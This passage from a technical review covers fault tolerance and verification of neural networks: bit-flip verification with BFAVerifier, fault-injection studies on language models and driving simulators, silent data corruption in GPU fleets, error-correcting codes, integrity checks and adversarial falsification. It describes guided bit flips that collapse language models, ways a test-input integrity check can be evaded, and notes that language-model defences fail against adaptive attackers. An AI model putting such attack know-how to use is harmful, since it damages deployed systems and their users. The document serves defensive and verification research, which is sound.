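The theorem also doesn't cover some important faults. Its proof depends on the network using the same weight in two places, as the small example did with q. Convolutional networks reuse weights this way, but Wurm leaves open how hard the problem is when each weight appears only once. The case of a single corrupted parameter and the safety question for networks without activation functions are also open. The theorem allows weights to take any value in an interval, whereas a bit flip can produce only a few specific values. This assumption most closely matches analog hardware, where every weight is slightly off at once.

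*Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy* (2026) proves that a little random noise in the weights does not make hard cases easy to verify when the noise follows a rounded and clipped normal distribution. Unless every problem in NP has a fast randomised algorithm, no sound verifier that always reaches an answer takes polynomial time on average over such noise. But the verifier in this result is given the noisy weights, so the paper doesn't cover a fault that occurs after verification.

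### Small errors in every weight

A practical method already exists for analog networks. In *Formally Verifying Analog Neural Networks Under Process Variations Using Polynomial Zonotopes*, Abu-Haeyeh, Ladner and colleagues (2026) describe the neuron circuit and its manufacturing variations with polynomials, then enclose the outputs with polynomial zonotopes. This took seconds, while the usual random simulations took up to a day.

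The enclosures contained up to 99% of the simulated variations. At least about 1% fell outside, so the enclosures do not strictly bound the circuit's behavior. This is probably because the proof covers the polynomial model, which only approximates the circuit.

Another approach is to find the smallest weight error that would change a given answer. *Theory of Minimal Weight Perturbations in Deep Networks* (2026) derives formulas for this error and contrasts them with earlier work that computed regions of weight values within which the prediction provably stays the same.

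### A few flipped bits

Bit flips need a different approach because they may change very few weights, but by a lot. In *Verification of Bit-Flip Attacks against Quantized Neural Networks*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2025) present BFAVerifier, which they describe as the first tool to prove that no such attack can succeed. It covers quantized networks, which store their parameters as small integers. In the fault model, an attacker can corrupt any m parameters (weights or biases) by flipping at most n bits in each.

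Their example uses 4-bit integers in two's complement, the usual format for signed integers. The four bits are worth −8, 4, 2 and 1, so 1111 stands for −1. The network multiplies the stored integer by a step size, here 1/7, to get the weight. For the input (1, 1), the two hidden neurons output 0 and 1. The score for the first class is 0, and the score for the second equals this weight.

| Flipped bit | Stored bits | Stored value | Weight, and score for second class | Winning class |
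|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1111 | −1 | −0.143 | First |
| Worth −8 | 0111 | 7 | 1 | Second |
| Worth 4 | 1011 | −5 | −0.714 | First |
| Worth 2 | 1101 | −3 | −0.429 | First |
| Worth 1 | 1110 | −2 | −0.286 | First |

Only the flip of the sign bit changes the classification. In a network that stores its weights in 32-bit floating point, one flip can change a weight far more. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, a weight of 0.078125 becomes about 2.7 × 10³⁷. They leave such networks to future work and suggest that testing is more useful for these networks, because attacks on them almost always succeed.

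### Enclosing one corrupted parameter

BFAVerifier assumes that only one parameter is wrong at a time (m = 1). For each parameter, it groups all the values that the parameter could take into one or two intervals and analyses them together, instead of using the obvious method of building and verifying a separate network for each possible fault.

1. Find two intervals, one without negative numbers and one without positive ones, that together contain every value the flips can produce.
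2. Bound the network's outputs for each interval, with the input also varying over its allowed region.
3. If the bounds are too loose to prove the property, cut the interval in half and repeat. If the proof still fails for a single value, mark the parameter as unresolved.

The 4-bit example shows why it helps to bound negative and positive values separately. A single interval covering the five stored values is [−5, 7], which gives a score between −0.714 and 1 for the second class and proves nothing. The interval also includes values such as 3 that no single flip can produce. With the signs separated, the intervals are [−5, −1] and [7, 7]. The first gives scores from −0.714 to −0.143, which proves that all the faults in it are harmless and leaves only the sign-bit flip to consider.

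The bounds in step 2 come from SymPoly, an extension of a linear-bound method called DeepPoly. SymPoly bounds the uncertain weight and the ReLU before it together, as a single function w × ReLU(v). Suppose v lies between −1 and 1, so that ReLU(v) lies between 0 and (v + 1)/2. Then

- for w in [2, 3], the product lies between 0 and 3(v + 1)/2;
- for w in [−3, −2], it lies between −3(v + 1)/2 and 0;
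- for w in [−2, 3], it lies between −(v + 1) and 3(v + 1)/2.

The last range is looser because the tool has to allow for both signs. After this step, the remaining weights are known, so ordinary linear bounds work for the rest of the network. Zhang and colleagues expect the bounds to be less precise for convolutional layers, which use the corrupted weight in several places.

### The exact fallback

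If any parameters remain unresolved, BFAVerifier turns to integer programming. It lists every value each of these parameters could take and gives each value a switch that is either 0 or 1. In the example, the stored value becomes

−1 + 8s₁ − 4s₂ − 2s₃ − s₄,

where exactly one switch is 1. With several unresolved parameters, exactly one switch among all of them is 1, because only one parameter is corrupted. A solver then searches over the switches, the inputs and the on-off states of the ReLUs. It either finds a fault and an input that break the property or proves that there are none.

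This doesn't conflict with Wurm's result, because the weight now has only a finite list of possible values. It still multiplies an unknown activation, but linear constraints can express the product of a switch and a bounded number exactly. Zhang and colleagues classify the problem as NP-complete, like ordinary verification. Their proof guesses a suitable input directly, the step that Sälzer and Lange had to repair for ordinary networks. The same repair works here, because once the flipped bits are chosen, the result is an ordinary network.

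The exact method applies only to ReLU networks. For smooth activation functions such as the sigmoid, BFAVerifier uses only SymPoly and may return no answer.

### What BFAVerifier proved

Zhang and colleagues tested networks with 30 to 5,120 hidden neurons, 4 or 8 bits per parameter, and up to 1, 2 or 4 bit flips within the corrupted parameter. They first used digit classifiers to compare SymPoly with a slower method that checks each fault separately. SymPoly proved between 95% and 99% of the tested parameters safe, depending on the setting. It matched the slower method on nearly every parameter and proved a few more safe.

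For 8-bit networks, SymPoly took about 15 hours of GPU time in total, while checking each fault separately took 488 hours, more than 30 times as long. For 4-bit networks, the times were 14 and 73 hours. SymPoly saves more time on 8-bit networks because up to four bit flips can turn an 8-bit parameter into any of 162 other values, but a 4-bit parameter into only 15.

This comparison used a random sample of parameters. The largest network has about 6.1 million, of which the sample covered roughly 1,100, so the test says little about whether that network as a whole is safe. For smaller networks, BFAVerifier checked every parameter, with a limit of an hour per task:

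| Networks | Tasks | Proved safe | Attack found | Timed out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu (aircraft collision avoidance), 8 bits | 165 | 14 | 133 | 18 |
| Digit classifiers with 3 or 5 layers of 100 ReLUs | 720 | 612 | 20 | 88 |
| Digit classifiers with 30 to 250 neurons, 8 bits, one flip, unchanged images | 120 | 51 | 69 | 0 |

All of these properties held before the faults. On ACAS Xu, SymPoly found between 98% and 99.9% of the parameters safe on average, depending on the property, yet most tasks ended with an attack. A high share of safe parameters can be misleading because a network is safe only if every parameter is safe.

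The proofs were harder when the input image could change as well as the weights. For the classifiers with layers of 100 neurons, BFAVerifier proved 239 of the 240 tasks with unchanged images and found an attack in the other one. All 88 timeouts came from tasks in which the image could change.

Zhang and colleagues observe that larger networks seem to resist bit flips better, but the results for their smaller classifiers suggest that other factors also matter. With 8 bits, one flip and unchanged images, the network with five layers of 30 neurons was safe on all 20 images, while the one with five layers of 50 was vulnerable on all 20.

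Even when the proof fails, engineers can limit protection to the parameters it leaves unresolved, because these include every parameter whose corruption alone could break the property. But the list of unresolved parameters applies to only one property and one region of inputs, so it may differ for another image.

### More than one corrupted parameter

Zhang and colleagues justify the limit of one parameter by noting that the most common attack tools typically flip only one bit. If several parameters can be wrong at once, separate proofs for each parameter aren't enough. Suppose the correct class leads by 1 and each of two faults reduces the lead by 0.6. Either fault alone leaves the answer unchanged, but together they may change it.

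The number of combinations grows very quickly. A network with K parameters of Q bits each has

C(K, m) × (C(Q, 1) + … + C(Q, n))ᵐ

ways to corrupt exactly m parameters with up to n flips in each, where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. For 100,000 parameters of 8 bits, this gives:

| Corrupted parameters (m) | One flip in each | Up to four flips in each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 800,000 | 16 million |
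| 2 | 3.2 × 10¹¹ | 1.3 × 10¹⁴ |
| 3 | 8.5 × 10¹⁶ | 7.1 × 10²⁰ |
| 4 | 1.7 × 10²² | 2.9 × 10²⁷ |

SymPoly handles all the values of a parameter together, so its work grows with the number of ways to choose the parameters but not with the number of flips. For m = 2, it would have to analyse about five billion pairs instead of 100,000 single parameters. On slightly larger networks, it took about six milliseconds per parameter for an unchanged image. At that speed, analysing all the pairs would take about a year per image.

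SymPoly can also let many parameters vary in the same run, which would cover every combination. But a flipped sign bit moves a weight by half the range its format can store. If every weight may move that far, the bounds will usually be too loose to prove anything. Zhang and colleagues leave open how to group the pairs so that the analysis is both fast and precise enough.

Another approach is to correct the faults. *Repair Brain Damage* (2026) proposes an error-correcting code that imposes linear constraints on the weights and intermediate results, so that errors violate the constraints and a program can recover the original values. The code works on networks that are already trained, adds no parameters, and can correct more errors in larger models. A proof would then have to cover only the faults the code fails to correct.

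## What do fault-injection experiments show, and what can they miss?

The existing proofs about bit flips cover small networks with one corrupted parameter at a time. For larger systems, engineers mostly rely on fault injection, which means deliberately introducing faults, usually in software or a simulator, and observing what happens. This works on systems of any size, including complete driving systems and language models with billions of parameters. But each experiment shows only where one fault leads, so the observed states are a subset of the fault span that may not include the worst states.

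### Designing an experiment

The experimenter first chooses where to inject faults, which can corrupt stored weights, the activations passed between layers, sensor readings, or the system's final commands. A fault injected close to the output is more likely to cause harm, but real faults may rarely reach that point.

Experimenters can select faults at random or use knowledge of the system to look for harmful ones. Random selection lets them estimate how often faults cause a failure, as long as the injected faults resemble real ones. Guided selection can show how bad the outcome may be, but not how often to expect it.

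The experimenter also has to define what counts as a failure. Tung, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption*, give the usual categories for the outcomes of hardware faults. A fault is benign if the output is still right, and corrected if a protection mechanism repairs the damage. An error that the hardware detects but can't repair is a detected unrecoverable error, and a wrong output with no signal of a problem is silent data corruption.

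These categories describe the output, not its consequences. Gutiérrez-Zaballa, Basterretxea and Echanobe (2025), in *Balancing Robustness and Efficiency in Embedded DNNs Through Activation Function Selection*, study networks that label every pixel of a road scene, and they count a failure if even one label changes. Jha, Banerjee and colleagues (2019), in *ML-based Fault Injection for Autonomous Vehicles*, count a hazard only if the car comes within a metre of the obstacle ahead or leaves its lane. The same fault could easily count as a failure in the first study but not as a hazard in the second, so failure rates from different studies are hard to compare.

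### How many trials are enough?

If there are N possible faults, the standard formula for the number of random trials is

n = N / (1 + e²(N − 1) / (t²p(1 − p))),

where e is the acceptable error in the estimated failure rate, t sets the confidence level, and p is the expected failure rate. Since p is unknown, experimenters usually set it to 0.5, which gives the largest n. For a margin of 2.5 percentage points at 95% confidence, e = 0.025 and t = 1.96. A list of 1,000 possible faults then needs about 606 trials, a list of 10,000 needs about 1,332, and a list of a million needs about 1,534. As N grows, n approaches t²p(1 − p)/e², or about 1,537, and never exceeds it. An opinion poll works the same way, which is why a large country doesn't need a much larger sample than a small one.

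The formula concerns the average failure rate and puts no limit on the damage from the worst fault. Gutiérrez-Zaballa and colleagues apply it to each layer separately, with at most 1,550 flips per layer. One of their networks has 31 million 32-bit parameters, so about a billion different single flips are possible. If 1,537 random flips in such a network were all harmless, the true failure rate could still be almost 0.2% at 95% confidence, which is nearly two million harmful flips.

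The average can also hide large differences between faults. In that network, the average error rate over all positions was 4.21%, but the standard deviation was 16.91% because a few positions caused severe errors while most caused hardly any.

Calculated averages have the same limitation. Bacellar, Chemudupati and colleagues (2026), in *From Arithmetic to Logic*, derive the expected squared error when every stored bit flips independently with probability p. For a weight stored as a B-bit integer, the variance of the error is

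p(1 − p)(4ᴮ − 1)/3.

With 4 bits, the last factor is 85, the sum of the squares of 8, 4, 2 and 1. If 3 in 10,000 bits flip, the typical (root-mean-square) error is about 0.16, but flipping the sign bit moves the weight by 8. For floating-point weights, the calculation leaves out infinite and undefined values, which may be the most damaging.

In *Understanding Fault Tolerance of Adversarially Robust Pruned Models*, Dangarikar and Merkel (2026) show that accuracy can depend heavily on which weights fail. They set 40% of the weights in a small digit classifier to zero and repeated the experiment five times. Accuracy averaged 70%, with a standard deviation of 31 percentage points. They had trained this network to resist hostile changes to its input. Networks trained this way lost accuracy at lower fault rates than ordinary ones, so robustness to one kind of disturbance is poor evidence of robustness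 to another.

### Random and chosen flips in language models

In *Rotated Robustness*, Liu and Chen (2026) injected random bit flips into OPT-125M, a language model with 125 million parameters. They stored most of its weights as 8-bit integers and flipped each bit with a probability of 3 in 10,000. They measured the damage by perplexity, which rises as a model gets worse at predicting text, and counted any perplexity above 100 as a collapse. At a perplexity of 100, the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 100 equally likely words.

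The model stayed close to normal in most of the 500 trials, but it collapsed in 26 of them (5.2%), and the worst reached a perplexity of 6,442. Each trial flipped many bits at once, yet Liu and Chen traced some of the collapses to a single bit. An experiment with only 20 trials would have had about a one in three chance of producing no collapses.

They then ran 1,000 trials on each of four larger models at the same flip rate:

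| Model | Bits flipped per trial | Collapses in 1,000 trials | Worst perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.86 million | 2 | 226 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 2.3 million | 1 | 153 |
| Llama-2-7B | 15.5 million | 1 | 934 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 15.7 million | 34 | 32,500 |

The last two models are about the same size, but one collapsed 34 times as often as the other. A failure rate of 0.1% is far smaller than the formula's margin of 2.5 percentage points. At that rate, an experiment with 1,537 trials would have about a one in five chance of producing no failures.

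When Liu and Chen used a guided search to choose the flips, all eight models they tested collapsed after between 2 and 18 flips. Llama-2-7B survived 999 of 1,000 trials with about 15.5 million random flips each, but collapsed after at most 18 chosen ones. These counts are upper limits on the number of flips needed, because a better search might find a smaller set.

### Guided selection in a driving simulator

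Jha and colleagues found a similar gap in two complete driving systems, NVIDIA's DriveAV and Baidu's Apollo, which they ran in simulators. Their tool, DriveFI, uses a statistical model to predict which faults would leave the car with less free road than it needs to stop. Simulating all 98,400 possible faults on the full list would have taken 615 days. DriveFI picked out 561 in less than four hours, and 460 of these caused hazards in simulation. Injecting 5,000 random faults over several weeks produced no hazards.

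Random faults did little because the driving systems correct themselves. They recompute their commands many times a second, combine several sensors and smooth their outputs, so the effects of a brief fault usually disappear before the car has moved far. Most situations also leave a wide safety margin. The 460 hazards occurred in only 68 of 7,200 simulated scenes. In one example, another vehicle changed lanes and cut the safety margin from 20 metres to 2. A fault increased the throttle at that moment, and the car crashed.

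The comparison probably exaggerates the benefit of guidance. If at least 460 of the 98,400 listed faults are hazardous, 5,000 random picks from the same list should include about 23 of them. The random experiments found none, which suggests they mostly tested milder faults. In 2,400 of these experiments, Jha and colleagues flipped bits in the results of GPU instructions, and only 1.9% of the flips changed a driving command. DriveFI instead set the outputs of whole software modules to extreme values. The paper also mentions a few hazards in campaigns whose faults lasted for 10 to 100 scenes, but is inconsistent about which campaigns these were.

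Guided selection can miss hazards too, since it finds only those its model predicts. DriveFI's model, for example, leaves out skidding, weather and the slope of the road, so the 97,839 faults it didn't pick are not necessarily safe.

### Do injected faults resemble real ones?

Many injection tools flip one random bit at a time. Tung and colleagues simulated a data-centre GPU down to its logic gates to find out what real defects do. In each run, they fixed one signal permanently at 0 or 1, as a physical defect might, while the simulated chip ran one of 63 small test programs. The simulations took more than three million hours of computing time.

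About 51% of the corrupted values were zero, 1% were infinite or undefined, and the remaining 48% were ordinary-looking wrong numbers. Fewer than 40% of those wrong numbers differed from the right one by a single bit. Errors were more common in the low-order bits and recurred at regular intervals in memory. An experiment that flips single bits uniformly therefore injects too many large jumps and too few errors that affect several bits or values at once.

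These differences also affect the calculated averages. Bacellar and colleagues acknowledge that real hardware can produce bursts of errors and permanently stuck cells, which can cause more damage across a layer than their formulas predict.

In *LLM-PRISM*, Tyagi, Hukerikar and colleagues (2026) tested how more realistic faults affect language-model training. They collected over 6,000 error patterns from a simulated NVIDIA H100 chip and injected such patterns during 7,664 complete training runs. The models tolerated infrequent faults well, but faults in some parts of the chip, or with some number formats, made training diverge catastrophically even at moderate rates. Tyagi and colleagues argue that earlier training studies were often too short to reveal delayed failures. Their experiments assume only one defect at a time.

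### Silent data corruption in large fleets

Meta (2025) puts silent data corruption at about one fault per thousand devices, compared with one per million for the bit flips that engineers used to worry about, but doesn't state the period for either figure. *Architecting for Hardware Diversity* (2026) lists silent corruption among the new problems Meta had to solve when it added AMD chips to its training fleet.

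ByteDance's *Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale* (Lei, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) gives more detailed figures. It covers 35 million GPU-hours of monitored language-model training, with 18 incidents on 13 faulty GPUs. This is one incident per 1.9 million GPU-hours, so a job on 10,000 GPUs would have one about every eight days. The rate fell as operators removed faulty GPUs, with 13 incidents in the first half of the period and 5 in the second.

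Other companies' figures are similar. Tyagi and colleagues cite Google's estimate of one event every week or two while training Gemini, and Meta's report of six interruptions in 54 days while training Llama 3 on 16,000 GPUs. But Meta counted only faults that stopped the job. At ByteDance, only 3 of the 18 incidents caused a visible training failure, so a count of interruptions can miss most of the corruption.

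Testing chips in advance catches only some of the faulty ones. All of ByteDance's GPUs had passed stress tests before they entered the training cluster. When Lei and colleagues later examined eight machines with known faults, the manufacturer's diagnostic tests detected faults in only two. The researchers also ran the same small training program 50 times on another faulty GPU, and only one run went wrong.

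Such faults are hard to catch. In *SDCs in the Wild*, a second ByteDance team (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied 23 defective GPUs and found that synthetic tests missed more than 60% of such devices. Many defects appeared only with particular input data. When the team replayed the workload that had triggered an alert, some GPUs gave a wrong result every time and others about once in 100 million replays. Only a quarter of the faults showed up in testing before deployment, and 40% emerged after about a year of use, so a chip that passes every test may still start to corrupt results later.

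### Error-correcting codes

Some defences repair faults before they can affect the output. An error-correcting code stores extra check bits that let the hardware correct a limited number of wrong bits. Data-centre memory usually has such a code, but it doesn't protect the calculations. It can also fail. One of the faults Lei and colleagues traced was a single flipped bit in GPU memory that the code should have caught.

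Rahaman, Lobo and colleagues (2026), in *SANAI*, store the check bits inside the less sensitive weights, so the code needs no extra memory. In their tests, accuracy stayed within about one percentage point of normal with up to 12% of the bits wrong. The checking circuit added 0.41% to the area of a small accelerator.

This result seems to depend heavily on Rahaman and colleagues' assumption that errors strike the protected weights but not the weights that hold the check bits. Their stronger code can correct up to 12 wrong bits in a group of 48 protected bits and 88 check bits. At an error rate of 12%, about 6 of the protected bits in each group are wrong on average, which the code can correct. If the check bits were equally exposed, about 16 bits per group would be wrong on average, more than the code can correct.

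### Bounded activations

Another defence limits how far an error can spread by replacing ReLUs, which can output arbitrarily large numbers, with sigmoids. A sigmoid's output stays between 0 and 1 no matter what happens to the weights before it. The final scores have no such limit, so a fault can still change the answer.

In experiments by Gutiérrez-Zaballa and colleagues, replacing ReLUs with sigmoids lowered the average error rate from 4.21% to 2.55%, and using hard sigmoids, which approximate sigmoids with straight lines, lowered it to 2.30%. After compression to 8-bit weights, the rates were 0.76% for ReLUs, 0.14% for sigmoids and 0.24% for hard sigmoids. The bounded networks were slightly less accurate without faults. Speed can be a bigger problem. The target chip couldn't compute sigmoids directly, so it processed 0.59 images per second with them, compared with 19.83 with hard sigmoids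 and 22.68 with ReLUs.

### Why a defence needs both kinds of test

Liu and Chen's defence rotates a language model's weights and activations so that no single stored weight has too much influence. When there are no faults, the rotations cancel out, apart from rounding error. Liu and Chen compared this defence with earlier methods, including FaR, which reroutes vulnerable connections, and RADAR, which checks groups of weights and disables any group that looks corrupted. They ran the random tests on four models and the guided tests on eight.

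| Defence | Random trials that collapsed | Chosen flips needed for a collapse |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1% to 3.4% | 2 to 18 |
| FaR | 0% | at most 46 |
| RADAR | 100% | at most 100 |
| Rotation | 0% | 79 to more than 100 |

FaR and the rotation defence looked equally good in the random trials, but FaR failed after far fewer deliberately chosen bit flips than the rotation defence did. RADAR did badly in the random trials because the flips were spread over so many groups of weights that it disabled too much of the model. It might do much better with the sparse faults that are more typical of real memory.

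Liu and Chen warn that zero failures in 1,000 trials does not guarantee zero risk. At 95% confidence, the true failure rate for each model could still be as high as 0.3%. Their tests also leave out faults in some parts of the model and in the data that the defence stores. The rotation slows prompt processing by 5% to 14%.

### Integrity checks

Integrity checks can limit how long corruption lasts, though they don't prevent it. The simplest method is to repeat a calculation and compare the results, which roughly doubles the work. For matrix multiplication, the main operation in training, a checksum adds much less work. Suppose a row (2, 3) multiplies a matrix with rows (1, 4) and (5, 2). The result is (17, 14), which adds up to 31. The matrix's rows add up to 5 and 7, and 2 × 5 + 3 × 7 is also 31. If a fault turns the 14 into a 6, the two totals no longer match.

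Rounding complicates this because it can make the totals differ slightly even on healthy hardware. Lei and colleagues found that with the 16-bit numbers common in training, an error had to be about 10,000 times as large as with 32-bit numbers for the checksum to detect it equally reliably. They therefore compute the checksums in 32 bits, repeat suspicious calculations while the GPU would otherwise be idle, and compare other results that training already computes twice. Together these checks caught all eight known faulty machines, and in production they slowed training by 0.86%. Lei and colleagues know of one further faulty GPU that the checks missed, and they can't rule out others.

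Checks that look only for infinite or undefined values are much weaker, since such values made up only 1% of the corrupted values in Tung and colleagues' simulation. *TrainSDC* (2026) tests a broader set of checks on two small language models. The checks detected 71% of the injected faults in one model and 63% in the other, with one false alarm in 1,628 fault-free steps. When a fault corrupted only 10 values, the detection rates fell to 43% and 41%.

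After deployment, a check can run a fixed test input through the model and compare the result with a stored reference. Karamat, Saif and Chamon (2025) point out in *BitFlipScope* that one such method, LM-Fix, misses bit flips that have little effect on the result. A single test input may not use every part of the network, and an attacker who knows the input can avoid detection. If a check finds corruption, reloading the weights from a stored copy restores the model, but only if that copy is intact.

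## What does a search for adversarial inputs establish?

Fault injection disturbs a system and records the result. An adversarial search also uses each result to choose the next disturbance, so it moves towards the worst behaviour it can find. Engineers call the search falsification when the goal is one concrete input or run that violates a specification.

A single violating input proves that the system can reach a bad state, and anyone can check this by running the system on that input. But a search that finds no such input doesn't by itself prove that bad states are unreachable, because a violating input may be among those it didn't test.

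Whether a single adversarial input refutes a robustness claim also depends on the claim. Jung and Szyller (2026), in *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries*, point out that one counterexample refutes a certificate that no allowed change to a given image alters the classifier's answer. But a claim that a classifier gets 90% of images right under attack allows for some failures, so a single failure doesn't refute it.

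### Gradient search on image classifiers

The standard search for image classifiers is projected gradient descent. The gradient of the network's error shows whether brightening or darkening each pixel would increase the error. The search moves each pixel a small step in the direction that increases the error, pulls back any pixel that has moved by more than the allowed ε, and repeats.

Suppose the right class leads by 0.3 + 2a − 3b, where a and b are the changes to two pixels, each at most 0.1 in size. Lowering the first pixel by 0.1 and raising the second by 0.1 cuts the lead to −0.2, so the classifier gives the wrong answer. Because this formula is linear, the gradient is the same everywhere and the search always finds the worst case.

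Real networks aren't linear, and the search can get stuck. Suppose the lead is

1 − ReLU(12x − 4), with x between −0.5 and 0.5.

At x = 0 the ReLU is inactive, so the gradient is zero. A search that starts there never moves and misses the failure at x = 0.5, where the lead is −1. Restarting from random points helps, but only points above 1/3, a sixth of the range, have a useful gradient. Five random starts would find the failure about 60% of the time.

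### Searching for a dangerous run

For a controller, the search has to choose a whole sequence of disturbances, and the simulator often provides no gradient. Falsification tools therefore turn the specification into a margin, a number that is positive if a run satisfies the specification and negative if the run violates it. They then search for a sequence that minimizes the margin.

*Large Language Models as Falsifiers for Cyber-Physical Systems* (Arjomandbigdeli, Zhou and Bak, 2026) illustrates this with a simulated car whose speed must not exceed 120 during the first 20 seconds. The margin is 120 minus the highest speed in that period. An input consists of seven throttle settings and three brake settings, each spread evenly over 50 seconds, and the simulator fills in the values between them. With full throttle for the first three settings and none afterwards, the car reaches 119.6, a margin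 of about 0.4. With full throttle throughout, it reaches 120.2, a margin of about −0.2. This second run is a counterexample because its margin is negative.

A more complicated specification combines the margins of its conditions, taking the smallest if all must hold and the largest if any one is enough. The combined margin can hide useful information when the quantities have different scales. For example, suppose a car's speed must stay below 35 for the first 4 seconds if its engine stays below 3,000 revolutions per minute for 30 seconds. A run violates this requirement only if the engine stays below 3,000 and the car still reaches 35 in the first 4 seconds. If the engine peaks at 3,500, the margin is 500 whether the car's speed peaks at 30 or 34, so the search can't rank the second run as closer to breaking the speed limit.

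Tools differ mainly in how they choose the next input. Some fit a faster approximation of the system to the runs so far and search the approximation instead, which helps when one simulation takes hours. Others use reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which disturbances reduce the margin. Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues use a language model to propose inputs, giving it the signal names and the time at which the margin was smallest.

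### The 2026 falsification competition

Falsification tools have competed every year since 2017, according to *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020). *ARCH-COMP 2026 Category Report* (Khandait, Arcaini and colleagues, 2026) compares eight tools against purely random search. Each tool made ten attempts per requirement, with up to 1,500 simulations per attempt. The table gives the number of successful attempts and, in brackets, the average number of simulations they took. All four requirements concern a simulated car whose inputs change in steps.

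| Requirement | Random search | CRLFal | ForeSee | GLLMPro | Ψ-TaLiRo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed below 120 for 20 seconds | 0 | 10 (31) | 8 (473) | 10 (1) | 5 (1,132) |
| Engine below 4,750 rpm for 10 seconds | 10 (19) | 10 (21) | 7 (52) | 10 (1) | 10 (14) |
| After a shift into fourth gear, stay there for 2.5 seconds | 10 (48) | 10 (23) | 10 (40) | 10 (161) | 10 (37) |
| Speed below 50 for 8 seconds if engine stays below 3,000 rpm for 30 seconds | 10 (472) | 10 (53) | 10 (252) | 9 (317) | 6 (782) |

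CRLFal uses reinforcement learning, ForeSee searches a tree of the specification's parts, GLLMPro uses the language model GPT-5, and Ψ-TaLiRo fits a statistical model to earlier runs. Ψ-TaLiRo was at a disadvantage because it shared its 1,500 simulations among all the requirements for the same car.

The language model broke the speed limit on its first simulation every time, probably because the signal names suggest that pressing the accelerator makes a car go faster. That knowledge helps less with gear changes, where GLLMPro needed more than three times as many simulations as random search. Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues' tool showed a similar contrast. It came first on 14 of 21 requirements against the 2025 competitors, but it broke a requirement for a magnet controller in only one of ten attempts, each limited to 100 simulations. Random search broke that requirement every time, after 39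 simulations on average.

Khandait and colleagues do not name a winner, partly because some tools need a lot of tuning. The developers of one tool, ATheNA, studied each model in advance and wrote hints for the search by hand.

The organisers also rerun the reported counterexamples, because these can be wrong. One tool checks the signals only at certain moments, so the full check did not confirm some of the tool's reported violations. In another case, every throttle angle was below the limit of 61.2 degrees, but the results file rounded some of them to exactly 61.2, which the rules forbid.

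### Looking for the likeliest failure

In many environments, there is almost always some sequence of disturbances that causes a failure. For example, an oncoming car can swerve across the road too late for any controller to prevent a crash. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2018) therefore searches for the most likely failure instead of the most severe one.

The method needs a simulator and a probability for each disturbance. The search receives a reward if the run ends in failure, and otherwise a penalty that grows with the run's distance from failure. It also adds the logarithm of each step's probability to the score, which favours likely sequences. For example, ten disturbances with a probability of 0.5 each have a joint probability of about 1 in 1,000. Nine with a probability of 0.9 and one with a probability of 0.0001 have a joint probability of about 1 in 26,000.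 If both sequences cause a collision, the search scores the first higher, although none of its steps is nearly certain.

Lee and colleagues applied this to prototypes of ACAS X, which will replace TCAS, the current collision-avoidance system on airliners. The failure was a near mid-air collision, in which two aircraft come within 100 feet vertically and 500 feet horizontally. The search controlled how the pilots flew when they had no advice to follow. The pilots always obeyed the system's advice, five seconds after the first instruction and three seconds after later ones.

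The search found near collisions in 18 of 100 encounters between two aircraft and in 25 of 100 encounters among three. With the same computing time, ordinary random simulation found none in two-aircraft encounters. These figures are not accident rates, because Lee and colleagues chose starting positions likely to lead to trouble and then searched for moves that would result in a near collision. They say it is uncertain whether near collisions were impossible in the other 82 two-aircraft encounters or the search missed them.

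They also searched for encounters that ended in a near collision with ACAS X but not with TCAS, and for the reverse. Each search simulated 27,000 runs. The first found 28 such cases and the second found 39. This agrees with ordinary simulations, which also show ACAS X to be safer, but the counts depend on which encounters the search covered.

### Attack and proof as a bracket

Accuracy under attack is the share of images that a classifier gets right and for which a search finds no alteration that causes an error. It is an upper bound on the true robust accuracy, because the search may have missed some failures. If the verifier is sound, certified accuracy is a lower bound, because some robust images may lack a proof.

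Kaulen's certified classifiers, described earlier, provide both figures. For the narrower CIFAR-10 network and changes of up to 2/255 per pixel, the certified accuracy is 66.04%. The verifier found counterexamples for 10.92% of the images, and counting every other correctly classified image as robust gives an upper bound of 72.62%.

The gap consists of images for which the tool found neither a proof nor a counterexample. More computing time could narrow it from either end. For the same design trained for changes of 8/255, the range is much narrower, from 35.49% to 36.83%. This means only that the network's robustness is known more precisely, not that the network is more robust.

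Certified accuracy and accuracy under attack give lower and upper bounds on robust accuracy only if they concern the same network and the same set of input changes. *Certified vs. Empirical Adversarial Robustness via Hybrid Convolutions with Attention Stochasticity* (2026) plots one against the other, but its certificates limit the overall length of the change, while its attack limits the change to each pixel value. Changing each of a CIFAR-10 image's 3,072 values by 8/255 produces a change of length about 1.74, which a certificate for lengths up to 1 would not cover.

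Training can also target either a lower or an upper bound on the worst error. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026) explains that adversarial training reduces the error on inputs found by a search, which is a lower bound, while certified training reduces an upper bound. Networks trained only against attacks are often hard to certify, and certified training tends to reduce accuracy, so the best recent methods combine the two. Melis and colleagues propose a method in which one network learns from a second network trained against attacks, while interval bounds keep the first network easy to verify. This raised certified accuracy by up to 5.4 percentage points over a related method.

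### Defences that fell to a better search

The upper end of the bracket has often been far too high. In 2018, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner examined nine defences for image classifiers, all from papers just accepted at a leading machine-learning conference. Seven of the defences depended on making the gradient useless to an attacker, much as the inactive ReLU does in the example above. New attacks broke six of those seven completely and the other partly.

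Two years later, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues broke all 13 defences they selected from leading conferences, even though the developers had tried to test each defence against attacks designed for it. They chose the defences for their teaching value, so the result is weak evidence of how often defences fail in general. Croce and Hein provided broader evidence the same year by running a standard set of attacks, AutoAttack, on more than 50 published models. They found lower accuracy than the developers had reported in all but one case, often by more than ten percentage points.

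Stronger searches still change the results, though sometimes only slightly. Murray ran two gradient searches on 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, each with 100 steps and five restarts. The basic search changed the network's answer for 3,148 images. The stronger one, taken from AutoAttack, changed it for 3,342, including all of the first 3,148. Using only the basic search would have overestimated the share of robust answers by about two percentage points.

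For language models, too, many defences that seemed strong in their developers' tests have failed against attackers who adapted to them.

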